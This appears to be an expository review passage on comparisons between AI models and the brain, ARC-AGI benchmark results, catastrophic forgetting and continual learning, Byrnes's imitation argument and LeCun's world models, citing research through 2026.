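They used centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead of fitting weights. CKA compares how two systems relate pairs of inputs (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*). If a brain responds similarly to two beaches and differently to a train, a network that does the same gets a higher score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

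Among the language models, alignment correlated at 0.89 with performance on a collection of reasoning and knowledge tests. Among the vision models, it correlated at 0.53 with image classification accuracy. Squaring these correlations gives the proportion of variation that alignment and performance share, about 79% for language and 28% for vision.

Shen and colleagues also followed some models through training. The language models' alignment levelled off after about 10% of training, when their scores on two language tests had reached only about half of their maximum. The vision models reached about 85% of their maximum alignment in the first 20% of training, while their accuracy rose more gradually. Shen and colleagues suggest that models may need to develop brain-like representations before they can reach higher performance.

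The order of events does not establish that. A network may learn which words and objects go together before it can use them to answer questions, and alignment may reflect only that first stage. Many tests also give no credit for partial progress, so a model can improve for some time before its score rises.

The 0.89 figure is less relevant to language than it sounds, because the volunteers looked at photographs and never read the captions. It compares how people and models organise the content of scenes. CKA may also be unreliable. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) tested it on recordings of people processing language. CKA gave similar scores whether the model had received the real text or random tokens, and even gave untrained models higher scores than trained ones. Shen and colleagues used different recordings, so it is unclear whether their results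 have the same problem.

### The order of processing

fMRI is too slow to show the order in which the brain processes a word. Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the magnetic fields of active neurons many times a second. Three people each listened to 10 hours of audiobooks, and the researchers compared their recordings with 22 language models. They fitted the linear map in the opposite direction, predicting each layer's activity from the brain.

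In trained networks, early layers best matched brain activity soon after a word began, and deeper layers best matched later activity. Averaged over nine models, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match was 0.99. Untrained networks showed no such order. Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer, showed the same order as the other trained networks, so the order does not depend on the transformer's design.

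The match depended on the model's size and the amount of context it received. In a family of models that differ only in size, the correlation rose from 0.44 for the smallest (14 million parameters) to 0.96 for the largest (12 billion). Giving another model the preceding 1,000 words instead of no context raised its correlation from 0.19 to 0.93. Both effects showed diminishing returns, and a model with 70 billion parameters did little better than one with 3 billion.

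A correlation of 0.99 means that the layers come in nearly the same order as the brain's responses. A model could reach that correlation and still predict the responses poorly. Any system that combines words into larger meanings may have to do some steps before others. Raugel and colleagues leave open whether the shared order comes from next-word training or from the structure of language.

### Simple explanations for high scores

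*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the three datasets behind the 2021 result. Earlier researchers had shuffled the data before dividing it into training and test sets. Brain signals change slowly, so the response to a test sentence often resembled the response to a neighbouring sentence in the training set. In the main dataset, a model given only information about which recordings were close together in time, and none about language, beat GPT2-XL.

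Feghhi and colleagues then kept whole passages out of the training set and looked for simple features that could replace GPT2-XL. One was a static word vector, a list of numbers that represents a word the same way in every sentence. The table shows how much of the brain activity that GPT2-XL explained could also be explained by the simpler features, in two experiments where people read short passages.

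| Features, added one after another | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39% | 61% |
| Static word vectors | 81% | 90% |
| Different senses of the same word | 86% | 93% |
| Sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

Most of GPT2-XL's success at predicting brain activity therefore required only the words in a sentence, its length and its place in the passage. Untrained versions of GPT2-XL had also predicted brain activity, which led some researchers to speculate that the transformer design is naturally brain-like. Sentence length and position explained at least 98% of the untrained versions' success. In a third dataset, from people listening to stories, even the trained model did no better than chance. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, a later version of the analysis, reports that better next-word prediction did not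 reliably go with higher brain scores in these datasets once the researchers corrected the method.

The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase accepts the correction but warns against extending it to the whole field. In *Open reviews* (2025), he points out that the three datasets are small and unusual, and that many laboratories already kept their training and test material properly separate. One study he cites, with fMRI recordings from 100 people and MEG recordings from 95, found that better next-word predictors matched the brain better. Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between simple features and language models may be larger in datasets with more recordings per person.

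Parra tested another possible explanation, that any large trained transformer would score well. Three transformers trained on proteins instead of text showed no alignment with the brain activity of people reading sentences. High scores therefore depend on learning about language, though they may still depend mostly on individual words. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) supports that possibility. A model's representations of words in context predicted brain activity better than the model's context-free input did, but across the whole brain, the representations in context had no broad advantage over good static word vectors.

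The harshest verdict comes from Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*. To pass Jia's test, a model has to do four things:

- predict brain activity better than strong controls, such as random features or the model's own features shifted in time;
- reproduce the pattern of similarities between one brain recording and another;
- get worse at predicting the relevant brain activity when Jia removes a particular mechanism from its representations;
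- come close to the reliability of the brain recordings themselves.

None of the 146 comparisons passed any of the four parts. Many would have looked like successes under a looser standard. For example, 196 of 414 prediction results beat a simple baseline before Jia applied the stronger controls.

But Jia's standard may be too strict. A human brain might fail it too, in which case a language model's failure would mean less. In one dataset, repeated recordings of brain activity passed a version of the second and fourth parts. In another, one person's brain activity did not match another person's well enough. Only a signal that Jia had planted in simulated data passed all four parts.

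Researchers have no agreed way to resolve such disputes. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) contrasts language with vision, where neuroscientists already knew a sequence of brain areas that they could compare with a network's layers. They don't understand the stages of language processing nearly as well, so they have no comparable standard for judging whether a network matches the brain.

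### Models that improve without becoming more brain-like

AlKhamissi and colleagues followed eight models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, through training on about 300 billion tokens. They measured the models' alignment with five sets of brain recordings, mostly from the language network, a group of areas on the left side of the brain that respond strongly to language. Alignment began to rise after about 128 million tokens, peaked at around 2 to 8 billion tokens, and then levelled off or fell.

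The rise in alignment closely tracked the models' improvement in grammar, but their world knowledge and commonsense reasoning kept improving long after alignment stopped rising. When AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same number of units from every model, larger models were not reliably more brain-like.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also compared each model's prediction errors with how long 180 people took to read each word. Early in training, the models tended to make larger errors on the words that slowed people down. This match weakened as the models became better than people at predicting text.

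Other recent studies also found that alignment stops rising early. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) reports that models with 3 billion parameters predict brain activity as well as models with 7 to 14 billion. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports that models started predicting the left side of the brain better than the right at about the time they started writing grammatical text. This change did not coincide with progress in mathematics or reading comprehension.

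These findings seem to contradict Shen and colleagues' correlation of 0.89, and *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025) also reports a positive link between performance and alignment. Part of the conflict arises because the studies use different models, brain areas, measures and numbers of units. Very small models are poor at language and match the brain poorly, so a comparison that includes them is likely to find that alignment increases with ability, while a comparison of larger models may find little difference. In one study that López-Cardona and colleagues describe, controlling for the number of units reduced or even reversed the advantage of larger models.

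The choice of brain area matters especially for claims about general intelligence. People with damage confined to their language areas can lose much of their language and still do mathematics and reason well. A model could therefore match the language network perfectly without sharing anything with the parts of the brain that solve mathematical problems. In *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, Xiao, Du and Lin (2026) say that researchers still know too little about how language models correspond to the brain mechanisms behind higher-order thinking.

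### Experiments that change the model or the brain

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) made models less brain-like to test whether brain alignment affects what a model can do, which a correlation cannot show. They used small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, and fMRI recordings of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or transcripts of spoken stories.

Merlin and Toneva added a temporary part to each model and trained it to predict the brain recordings. They trained the rest of the model to make those predictions fail while remaining good at predicting text. For comparison, they trained other models in the same way but shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the story.

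The less brain-like models did worse overall across more than 200 language tasks, especially on grammar and meaning. Models that Merlin and Toneva trained to match the brain more closely improved. The results for GPT-2 were weaker. With one set of recordings they fell just short of statistical significance, and with the other they were inconsistent.

This is better evidence than a correlation, because Merlin and Toneva changed the alignment themselves. But brain activity during reading depends on the text's grammar and meaning, so removing all the information that helps predict this activity may remove information about grammar and meaning. That would make a model perform worse whether or not it worked like a brain. Removing the information needed to predict a French translation might have a similar effect. The experiment shows that brains and models represent some of the same useful information,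 but not that higher ability requires a brain-like method.

Researchers have also used models to control brain activity. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an experiment that used a GPT-based model to choose sentences predicted to strongly activate or suppress the brain's language network. The sentences had the predicted effects in new participants, which was a demanding test because the researchers could not adjust the model to those people's responses. The effects depended mainly on how surprising and how well-formed the sentences were, so the model captured something real about the language network but may not reproduce how it works.

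### Dopamine and reward learning

The best-known match between AI and the brain concerns a learning rule. In temporal-difference learning, a kind of reinforcement learning, a system estimates how much reward to expect from each situation and corrects the estimate whenever events turn out better or worse:

prediction error = reward + γ × value of the new situation − value of the old situation.

The value of a situation is the total reward the system predicts from then on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

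Suppose a light comes on before a monkey receives juice worth 1, and γ is 1. At first the monkey does not expect the juice, so the error when it arrives is 1. After training, the light has a value of 1. The error is now 1 when the light unexpectedly comes on, and then 0 if the juice arrives or −1 if it does not.

Wolfram Schultz recorded this pattern in the dopamine neurons of monkeys in the 1990s. The neurons first responded to the juice and later to the signal that predicted it, and their activity fell below normal when the juice did not arrive. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague explained the recordings with temporal-difference learning. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested whether this activity causes learning by using light to activate rats' dopamine neurons when an expected reward arrived. The rats then learned about a signal that they would otherwise have largely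 ignored.

An idea from AI led to a discovery about the brain. In 2017 AI researchers improved performance on video games by having networks learn the whole range of possible rewards instead of only the average. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues looked for the same thing in recordings of dopamine neurons from mice that received drops of liquid of unpredictable size. Some neurons became more active after fairly small drops, and others only after large ones. If every neuron tracked the average, all of them should have switched from a decrease in activity to an increase at the same drop size. Dabney and colleagues could use the neurons' responses to roughly reconstruct how often each size occurred.

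The match between dopamine signals and temporal-difference learning is stronger evidence of a shared method than a brain score, because the theory predicts what each neuron should do and experimenters can interfere with the signal. Neuroscientists still debate how much the theory explains. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues reported that dopamine in mice fitted a different theory better, one in which animals look back from a reward to find its likely cause. Some similarity was also to be expected, because Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning partly from theories of how animals learn.

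Reward learning is also only part of how brains learn. Dopamine can signal that something went better than expected, but this does not explain how the cortex builds a model of the world. Byrnes considers that model-building the missing part of current AI.

### Grid cells in navigation networks

Grid cells are neurons that become active when an animal reaches any of several regularly spaced places, which form a triangular grid across the floor. In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, trained a network to keep track of a simulated rat's position from its speed and turns. About a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like patterns. The researchers then used the network in an agent that learned to find its way through virtual mazes. The agent took shortcuts when new routes opened, and it navigated worse when they silenced its grid-like units.

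Many people saw this as a network arriving at evolution's solution by itself. In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained thousands of networks on similar tasks with different settings. Nearly all learned to track position, but few developed grids. Whether grids appeared depended on details such as how the researchers represented the correct position during training. The settings that worked best for producing grids were hard to justify from biology.

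Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and colleagues replied that their theory had already predicted which settings would produce grids. Even so, a network can learn to navigate without grids. If researchers try many designs and publish the one that looks most like a brain, some of the resemblance comes from how they chose it. The same could happen with brain scores, where researchers often report the best layer of the best model.

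### From similar representations to similar ability

A model can have a high brain score and still lack abilities that people have. GPT2-XL reached the noise ceiling in one dataset, but it could not reliably solve simple arithmetic problems or follow instructions. Brain scores are also a poor guide to further progress, since later models became far more capable with little or no gain in alignment with the brain's language network.

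Similar representations also don't show that two systems learned in similar ways. López-Cardona and colleagues describe a study in which models trained on 100 million words, the BabyLM limit, aligned with brain recordings almost as well as the best-aligned models trained on billions of words. This fits the BabyLM results on grammar, but it doesn't explain how people gain their wider knowledge and reasoning from so little text.

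Alignment with human brains is an even weaker guide to whether AI can surpass people. A model that responded exactly as a human brain does would get the highest possible score, but a superintelligence would have to do things that no human brain can do. Recordings of ordinary people reading stories cannot show whether a network could do those things. A low score would not rule out that ability either, since a network can solve a problem by a different method from the brain's.

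The recordings count against the claim that language models have nothing in common with the brain. Training on text gives the models information about words, grammar and meaning that the brain also uses, and they process it in a partly similar order. This modestly supports the idea that successors to current methods could keep large trained networks as one part of a more capable system. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) proposes a more limited use for the similarities, treating AI models as laboratory organisms that neuroscientists can alter in ways they could never alter a person.

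Most of these comparisons also leave out learning during use. The researchers freeze a network's weights and compare its responses with recordings of people reading, listening or looking at pictures, so a model could match every recording and still be unable to learn a new job.

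## Experiments on learning new tasks and retaining them

Researchers can directly test whether an AI system can learn a new job by giving it an unfamiliar task. They can separately test whether it still has the skill a month later and whether learning it damaged older skills. In 2026 the best systems overtook people on the leading test of quick learning, but lasting learning has improved much less.

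### Intelligence as efficient learning

In Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, not the skills themselves. Chollet's reason is that developers can buy skill at almost any single task by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. Leaving out its finer weightings, his measure amounts to

intelligence ≈ average over many tasks of: difficulty of generalising ÷ (priors + experience).

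Priors are what a system knows before it starts a task, and experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning. Generalising is harder when the situations a system must handle differ more from those it has practised on. If two systems begin with the same knowledge and reach the same level of skill, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent.

Chollet's formula can give a very different result from ordinary scoring in Go. AlphaGo Zero beats human players, but it needed far more games to learn, so humans gained more skill per game. This comparison is not quite fair to the program, because people also bring years of general knowledge to the game, which Chollet's formula would count as a prior.

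*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. This doubt matters here because the definitions of superintelligence concern what a system can do. A system that learns slowly could meet them on any task for which enough experience exists, but it would struggle in a new branch of science or an unprecedented crisis, where nobody has the data yet.

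### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet designed a set of puzzles to go with his definition, now called ARC-AGI-1. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns each input into its output, and applies the rule to a new input. Here is a miniature example, in which each grid is a single column of four cells:

| | Input, from top to bottom | Output, from top to bottom |
|---|---|---|
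| Example 1 | red, empty, empty, empty | empty, empty, empty, red |
| Example 2 | empty, red, empty, grey | empty, empty, red, grey |
| Test | red, red, empty, grey | ? |

After the first example, the rule could be "move three cells down", "swap the top and bottom cells" or "fall to the bottom". The second example rules out the first two of these. Red cells fall until the floor or another cell stops them, and grey cells stay put, so the answer is empty, red, red, grey. Real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and every puzzle follows a different rule. The puzzles require only ideas that most children have by age four, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

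ARC-AGI-2 (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) combines several rules in one puzzle. In one example, the solver has to crop the picture to a framed rectangle, resize some coloured shapes and fit each into the hole of the same shape. The researchers tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public and kept only those that at least two people had solved.

The third version replaces puzzles with small games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can take a handful of actions, but gets no instructions and does not know the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers ran up to a million random moves on each game to check that nobody could pass the later levels by luck. The score for a level is the number of actions people need divided by the number the player needs,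 squared. A system that takes ten times as many actions as a person therefore gets 1% for that level, so a system with a very low score may still have completed some levels.

The table gives scores and, where ARC Prize or the competitors published them, costs.

| Version | People | Earlier AI systems | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | OpenAI's o3 preview (2024): 76% at about $200 a puzzle, 88% at about $20,000 | GPT-6.2: 98.5% |
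| ARC-AGI-2 | 75% of attempts succeeded | Claude Opus 4 (mid-2025): 8.6% at $1.93 a puzzle; NVARC (November 2025): 24% at $0.20; Gemini 3 Pro with extra software (late 2025): 54% at $31 | GPT-6.2: 95.8%; Fields Model: 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | People solved every game | GPT-5.5: 0.43%; GPT-5.6 (July 2026): 7.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% for $26,000 or 99.9% for $19,000, for all the games; GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3% or 100% |

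The low mid-2025 score comes from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. The newest scores for GPT-6.2 on the first two versions come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The two figures for each Astra model depend on how much it could remember between moves. Fields Model is Yi-Chia Chen's entry. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Chen won that year's ARC-AGI-2 competition with a system that runs offline.

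Claims that "humans score 100%" on these tests refer to people as a group. Individuals failed about a quarter of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles they tried, so the best models now do better than a typical person. But people are still cheaper. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of hiring a member of the public at about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, while Astra's run works out to a few hundred dollars per game.

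### Why the scores rose

From 2020 to early 2024, developers scaled language models up more than 10,000-fold, but as Chollet and colleagues note, the best ARC-AGI-1 scores rose only from 20% to about 34%. Scores jumped when systems began to adapt to each puzzle while working on it. Reasoning models do this by writing out hypotheses and checking them against the examples. One version of Gemini 3 solved a puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while a version set to reason longer used 138,000 on the same one.

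Another method, test-time training, briefly adjusts the network's weights using the new puzzle's own examples. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes what very small networks can achieve this way. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. For every puzzle, it starts from random weights and uses gradient descent to look for the puzzle's shortest description. It solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming graphics card. A recursive network with 7 million parameters, which revises its draft answer up to 16 times, reached 45%. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, got nearly the same score by training a small transformer from scratch for an hour and a half. These networks are between a hundred thousand and several million times smaller than the largest language models, so the larger models had evidently lacked a way of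 adapting.

A solver can earn a modest score on ARC-AGI-2 without a neural network. The one in Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, and it solved 13% of the public puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, it scored 31.5% on the competition's leaderboard. Case and Danger do not want the field to give up neural networks, and their result fits the view that networks benefit from an added search procedure.

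Some of the improvement on the first two versions probably came from familiarity with this kind of puzzle. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. As evidence of familiarity, *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when testers gave Gemini 3 a puzzle as a grid of numbers, the model's reasoning used the standard ARC colour for each number, although the testers had not mentioned colours or named the test.

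The newest scores support this suspicion. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, at 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, which use static puzzles, but at 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar games. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 89%, 57.5% and 0.4% on the same tests. Most of what these models learned from static puzzles did not carry over to the games.

The first leading models to try the games did just as badly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded attempts and the reasoning behind them. In a common failure, a model correctly identified what a single action did, built a false theory of the whole game around it, and failed to revise that theory.

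Poor memory was part of the problem. ARC Prize's standard test software lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports tests in which GPT-5.6 could instead keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. It solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the standard conditions.

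Memory made an even larger difference to GPT-6 Astra. With its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35% under the standard conditions and 97% with OpenAI's memory features. But better memory cannot fully explain the rise in scores, because scores under the standard conditions rose too. According to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 leads under those conditions with 81%, a few months after every model had scored below 1%.

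ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even when it succeeded, but with its memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It did this by writing down each game's rules and the positions of objects in its notes, using a compact algebraic shorthand of its own, and then planning whole sequences of moves. In a more generous setup where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added a module for combat when guards appeared, and checked its predictions against what happened next.

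Smaller systems can do much of this if programmers organise their memory well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open Chinese model, compressed to run on a single graphics card. The agent tests ideas in short bursts of moves and saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts to files. It scored 75.6% on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games.

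Developers could have generated thousands of practice games, as they probably did with puzzles, and that would weaken the result. The games also have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI. ARC Prize's next test, due in early 2027, will look for the ability to invent new ideas. Even so, anyone who believed in 2024 that neural networks could not learn unfamiliar rules from a few examples now has to explain these scores. For quick learning, the evidence favours the view that earlier systems lacked a procedure for forming and testing hypotheses, with enough memory to keep track of them, and that developers have since added one.

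### A profile of abilities

Astra's weights do not change as it learns a game, so it starts the next one no better at games in general unless someone saves its notes. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), a broader assessment by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, identified this failure to retain learning as the most serious gap in language models.

"A Definition of AGI" bases its test on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of data on which mental abilities tend to go together. The test covers ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points, and uses tasks like those psychologists give to people. A well-educated adult would score 100.

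| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total is a poor guide to what a model can do, because strength in one ability does not make up for the absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the mind to an engine whose performance is limited by its weakest part. They also warn that developers can hide a weakness, for instance by giving a model a huge working memory to make up for missing long-term memory.

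The weighting is debatable, since nothing in the theory implies that hearing matters exactly as much as mathematics. The scores are also out of date, and given the ARC-AGI results, a model from late 2026 would probably do better on reasoning and working memory. The zero for storing memories is harder to raise, because developers deploy their models with fixed weights.

### Why networks forget

Developers keep the weights fixed partly because new learning can destroy old learning, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A network with only two weights is enough to show how it happens. Suppose its output is

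*w*₁ × first input + *w*₂ × second input.

Task A is to output 1 when both inputs are 1. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises them equally until each is 0.5. Task B is to output 0 when only the first input is 1. Training on B lowers *w*₁ to 0 but doesn't change *w*₂, because the second input is 0. The network now gets B right, but its output on A has dropped from 1 to 0.5. Weights of 0 and 1 would have solved both tasks, and gradient descent would have found them if the training had alternated between A and B.

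In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found the same thing in a network that learned sums. After it had learned to add one, they taught it to add two, and it quickly lost the ability to do the earlier sums, unlike people, who don't forget how to add one when they learn to add two.

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain avoids the problem by using two learning systems. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in each side of the brain, stores individual events quickly and keeps them separate. It then replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly by mixing new events with old ones, much as the two-weight network avoided the problem by alternating between tasks A and B.

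Their theory drew on patients such as Henry Molaison, who lost most of his hippocampus on both sides to surgery in 1953. He kept his childhood memories and could still learn a new hand skill with practice, but he could not form lasting memories of new facts or events. Recordings from rats supported the idea of replay by showing that hippocampal neurons that were active together while a rat explored tended to be active together again while it slept. The division between hippocampus and cortex is not absolute, since later experiments found that the cortex can learn a new fact quickly if it fits well with what the animal already knows.

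A language model has rough counterparts to both systems. Its context, the text it is currently working with, records new information immediately and in detail, while its weights hold general knowledge that built up slowly. It has no automatic process for moving information from its context into its weights. Developers can do this themselves by collecting new material, mixing it with the old and training the model again. That works, so they can release a better model every few months despite the problem of forgetting. But forgetting still prevents a model from getting better at a particular job cheaply and every day, simply by doing it.

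### Byrnes's argument about imitation

In March 2026 Byrnes argued that supporters of many continual learning proposals misunderstand the problem. They worry about models losing track of information, but building new knowledge is harder. He argues that no system of notes could replace the 20 years in which a 15-year-old becomes a leading expert. He imagines a data centre full of geniuses, sealed off from the world for a century. If the geniuses were human, they would have developed whole new sciences and schools of philosophy by the time it was opened. Byrnes doubts that language models with fixed weights would produce anything similar, however much text they could process at once.

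He supports this with a thought experiment about a network that learns the video game Breakout by reinforcement learning. The network starts with random weights and improves over a million updates.

1. A transformer watches the entire process and learns to predict the player's next move at every stage.
2. The experimenter freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play by choosing the moves it predicts.
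3. It may well imitate a beginner, an intermediate player or an expert, because it has watched all of them.
4. To imitate the learning as well, it would have to keep improving as the original did, by discovering things that neither player had yet found.

Byrnes thinks the transformer will fail at the last step. The original player improves because a learning algorithm changes its weights a million times. The transformer's weights are fixed, so it would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes within its temporary activity. Training pushes it towards whichever fixed network predicts the moves best, which may not contain the player's learning algorithm. Solomonoff induction would find that algorithm, but is impossible to run.

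The same reasoning applies to a model trained to imitate people through their writing. It can imitate both someone who knows no category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, and someone who has studied it for a month. Byrnes doubts that it can imitate the learning during that month in a way that would extend to years of work in a field that does not exist yet.

His claim does not imply that language models are stupid or that they cannot lead to superintelligence. He accepts that activity within a network can substitute for a small number of weight updates. He also leaves aside systems in which ordinary software collects a model's experiences and trains it on them, because the training software, rather than the imitation, does the learning there.

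One objection to Byrnes is that transformers are more flexible than he allows. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with enough intermediate steps can carry out any efficient computation, which includes training another network. But training a network this way would be impractical. Even a small game-playing network has about a million weights, so writing out a million updates in full would take about 10¹² numbers. A modern agent would do better to write a training program and run it, which many can already do. By Byrnes's definition that is no longer imitation, but someone who only wants to know what AI can achieve may not care where the learning takes place.

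In a 2022 experiment that resembles Byrnes's own, Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer on the complete learning histories of reinforcement-learning agents. When they gave it new tasks with its weights frozen, it improved by trial and error. Byrnes is reluctant to take the result at face value. The new tasks were small and closely related to the old ones, so the transformer may have learned how to search for a goal in that kind of world rather than how to learn in general. Today's models have also had a great deal of reinforcement learning on top of imitation, which may reward better strategies for learning within a context. Astra's games are evidence that it can learn new rules this way, but they take a person about 20 minutes at most, and Byrnes's argument is about learning over years.

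### Attempts to make learning last

The simplest proposal is to give a model a longer context and put everything it needs to know there. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and example sentences for Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. The model translated about as well as a person who had studied the same material, which seems to count against Byrnes's doubts about models learning a new field from a textbook. But Seth Aycock and colleagues repeated the exercise with different parts of the book and found that nearly all the benefit came from its translated examples rather than its explanations of the grammar. The models of the time were matching patterns in the examples more than learning the rules of the grammar. Later models reason much better and might get more from the explanations.

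External memory goes further, since files can outlast any context. Frieder's agent depends on it, and Faisal reports that the competition's best paper gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, which it could search with code. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a similar agent, which may not act on a theory until the theory correctly accounts for everything recorded so far. One reader asked Byrnes why a system that filled its database with the contents of a thousand unwritten textbooks would not count as learning continually. Byrnes answered that this is not what he means by the term. The disagreement is partly about words, but an experiment could settle the more important question of whether a model can use those thousand books as an expert would, combining ideas from all of them without looking each one up. This matters because a person who has to consult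 a manual at every step is slower than an expert and misses connections.

The most direct approach is to change the weights. Updating all of them is expensive, so developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a large table of weights *W* as it is and adds a correction:

new weights = *W* + *B* × *A*.

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. *B* can have 4,096 rows and only 8 columns, and *A* can have 8 rows and 4,096 columns, which leaves 65,536 numbers to learn, or 1/256 as many. Learning them still normally takes many steps of gradient descent for each new document.

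In February 2026 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented a shortcut called Doc-to-LoRA, which trains a second network to read a document and produce *A* and *B* for it in one pass. The language model can then answer questions about the document without having it in its input. In one test, Sakana hid a single fact in a long stretch of irrelevant text. The adapted model recalled the fact almost perfectly even when the text was more than four times as long as the model could normally read. This transfers information from temporary memory to weights, as the hippocampus is thought to help the brain do. But recalling a hidden fact is much less demanding than mastering a profession, and a series of such corrections might interfere with one another.

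Two experiments from 2025 measured how serious that interference can be. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model write study notes on a passage and then train on them. The model answered 47% of questions about the passage from memory, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passage alone. But its memory of earlier passages got worse as it studied more of them.

Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta tried to prevent this forgetting with a network that has a large bank of separate memory slots. They taught it new facts and then retested it on questions it could already answer. Its score on the old questions fell by 89% after ordinary training of all the weights and by 71% with LoRA. When they updated only the few slots most relevant to the new facts, the score fell by 11%, even though the network learned just as many new facts.

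Forgetting therefore looks like a problem that an added component can fix, since a change to the architecture removed most of it in Lin and colleagues' test and mixing in old data reduces it in ordinary networks. It is much less clear what would let a system keep building on its expertise for years. All of these results concern facts, short passages or brief games. To demonstrate such learning convincingly, researchers would have to leave a system in an unfamiliar field for months, with no outside help, and show that it kept improving after its notes were no longer enough. If that required a learning rule quite unlike gradient descent on text, Byrnes would be right that the foundation has to change, and the successor might have little in common with a language model.

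### World models and bodies

LeCun thinks that language models have the wrong foundation for another reason. To plan, he argues, a system needs a world model, which predicts how a situation will change if the system takes a particular action:

next state = *F*(current state, action).

A cat has a world model good enough to judge a jump. LeCun doubts that anything can learn such a model from text, because people rarely write down what everybody knows about how objects move. He also thinks predicting every pixel of a video is wasteful, since details such as how leaves flutter are unpredictable and hardly ever matter. His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of what comes next.

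Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, is the best-known test of the idea. Its developers trained a network to predict summaries of hidden parts of videos, using more than a million hours of video from the internet. They then froze that network and used 62 hours of robot recordings to train a second one to predict how a robot arm's movements would change the summary. To carry out a task, the system receives a photograph of the desired result and predicts the outcomes of many possible sequences of movements. It picks the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the photograph, makes the first movement, and repeats the process with a new camera image.

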